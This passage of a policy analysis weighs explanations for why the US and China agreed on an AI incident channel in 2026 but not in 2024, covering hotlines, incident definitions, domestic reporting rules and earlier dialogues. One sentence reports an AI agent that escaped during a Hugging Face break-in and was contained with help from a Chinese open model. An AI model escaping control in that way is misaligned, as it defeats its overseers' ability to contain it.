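Kimmel points to the talks that China suspended in 2022 and to the unanswered call about the balloon in 2023. He thinks that, as with the balloon, an AI hotline could go unused when an incident is politically sensitive. RSIS also doubted in 2024 that the two governments could fully separate AI from the rest of their relations.

Kimmel also polled seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. The former officials thought only two of twelve topics had a better than even chance of leading to a productive government dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll is tiny, and Kimmel found most respondents through his own contacts, but it suggests that people who have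 negotiated with Beijing expect little from such talks. American officials with similar experience may not have thought an AI line worth proposing in 2024.

China's conduct on AI does not fit this explanation very well. In 2024 it announced a second round of AI talks a month after suspending the arms control talks, and in September 2026 it went ahead with the New York meeting despite new American accusations about copied models. Both times, Beijing could have used the AI talks to show its displeasure but chose not to.

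A line for AI accidents would also not encourage American ships and aircraft to come closer, which Chinese experts fear a military hotline would do. When the AI agents involved belong to American companies, China would receive the warnings.

Some Chinese proposals go further than anything Bessent has described. Xiao suggests starting with "designated AI emergency contact points" between the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a more formal mechanism. The Yuyuan Tantian post argues that the reporting system must be more than a spoken promise, with consequences for a government that fails to report. If this is Beijing's negotiating position, China wants to require the two governments to notify each other, while Washington has so far offered only a way to do so. But strict duties are easy to ask for before the first emergency, and the post was probably meant partly for the public.

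China has also agreed to several crisis lines before, including the leaders' line and the defence telephone link. Its wariness has shown mainly when a call comes in, so it helps predict whether China will answer an AI line more than it explains why the two governments did not agree on one in 2024.

### No agreed incident and no reporting at home

This explanation depends on two conditions Paul Triolo gave VOA: domestic reporting rules for AI companies and an agreed threshold for telling the other government. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether the text defined an incident. An incident might mean a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash.

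The two countries sometimes mean different things by the same words. ICAS's *U.S. and China Should Have a Open-Minded AI Discussion* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general, on unofficial talks in Thailand, where it took the Americans "a while to understand" that the Chinese defined autonomous weapons differently. Kimmel has similar doubts about Xi's call for AI that is "secure and controllable", which an American might take to mean protecting users, while a Chinese official might also mean protecting domestic technology from foreigners.

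According to a June 2026 collection from Tsinghua University, to which Xiao contributed, the university and Brookings had held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue since October 2019, and each had published three reports on AI terms. Neither government appears to have adopted their definitions.

Trump and Xi reached an agreement without publishing a definition of an emergency, so the lack of a definition cannot have prevented an agreement. The Moscow hotline did not define an emergency either. But the lack of a definition can keep a line from being useful. In the hospital case, Beijing would not need a definition to know it wanted to call. Washington would need one much more, because it would have to decide whether to volunteer bad news about an American company, and it would first have to learn that news from the company. The reporting rules are therefore more urgent than the wording of the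 trigger.

### Nothing bad enough had happened

Many accounts of the 2026 talks imply that the danger was not yet real enough in 2024. Sullivan and American officials credited Mythos with the change, and Singer calls the new conversation "previously impossible".

The timing is consistent with the idea that crises prompt governments to set up such channels. The presidents agreed on a dialogue a month after the Mythos announcement. After the Hugging Face break-in, Bessent shifted from talking about criminals and terrorists to talking about an incident notification system. The Moscow hotline was also set up within a year of the Cuban missile crisis.

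Other crises created demand for a line but led to much less, or took far longer to produce one. The defence telephone link came seven years after the aircraft collision of 2001, and the balloon affair brought no firmer Chinese promise to answer calls.

Mythos was also a warning about what might happen, not an accident, and there were other reasons for Chinese interest. Chinese experts may have become more worried because of their own research. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered the lab's results similar to his company's.

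Kyle Chan suggests in The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the US lead gives him more room to approve talks. That would have been true with or without an accident.

Xiao writes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the escaped agent in the Hugging Face break-in, which in her view shows how important international cooperation is when an AI system fails unexpectedly. But anyone can download an open model, so using one would have required no contact between the two governments.

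Of the seven explanations, this one best accounts for the timing, particularly the shift in focus from keeping models away from criminals to reporting accidents. It explains the American change of mind better than the Chinese one, since Chinese scholars had been asking for talks before Mythos. It is of little help in predicting whether the promised channel will ever open.

### Whether "embryonic" is the right word

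The 2023–24 talks would count as an embryonic crisis channel if they had contained the beginnings of one and the 2026 agreement had grown out of them.

After the Geneva meeting, the talks seemed likely to grow. Geopolitechs expected a second round and quoted the American view that open communication on AI risk was part of managing competition responsibly. Xu and Sun (2024), in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, called the meeting a crucial step and wanted people outside government to take part. In June 2024, Chhabra spoke of having a channel open in case the two sides needed it.

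Personal contacts were the part of the talks that came closest to working as a crisis channel. For the rest of Biden's term, Yang Tao and his American counterparts knew who handled AI on the other side. Those contacts were lost by 2026, because the Americans had left and China had put He Lifeng in charge instead of the foreign ministry. Sun and Zhang had suggested in May 2024 that the two countries bring AI into their existing dialogue mechanisms. That is roughly what happened when AI was added to the trade talks, but those talks were an obvious choice anyway because they were held so often.

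The unofficial contacts lasted longer. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says mutual interest, not trust, kept its dialogue with Tsinghua going through periods of tension. But that dialogue began four years before Woodside, so it did not result from the official talks.

The talks have mattered most to scholars as a precedent. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the Geneva dialogue produced the Lima statement, though nobody has published the negotiating history that would prove it. It also reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wanted to extend the nuclear understanding to other nuclear powers and back it with practical methods for assessing and controlling the risks. Sullivan called Lima "a breaking of the seal" in the Los Angeles Times, and he urged Trump's team to continue.

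Officials in 2026 presented their talks as a new start. China's commerce ministry counted the September session as the first, and in November Bessent was still describing the dialogue as new, according to The Straits Times. This may only reflect the new format, or Trump's reluctance to build openly on Biden's work. Career officials may also have passed on their notes from Geneva. But there is no public evidence that anyone designing the incident channel drew on the earlier talks.

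"Embryonic" is therefore misleading. "Exploratory dialogue" would be more accurate, since each government learned how the other thought about AI and the talks set a precedent for meeting. The clearest continuity between 2024 and 2026 is the idea of human control, which appears in both the Lima nuclear clause and the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen. Even if both governments keep to that understanding, it would not give Beijing a contact to call about the hospitals.
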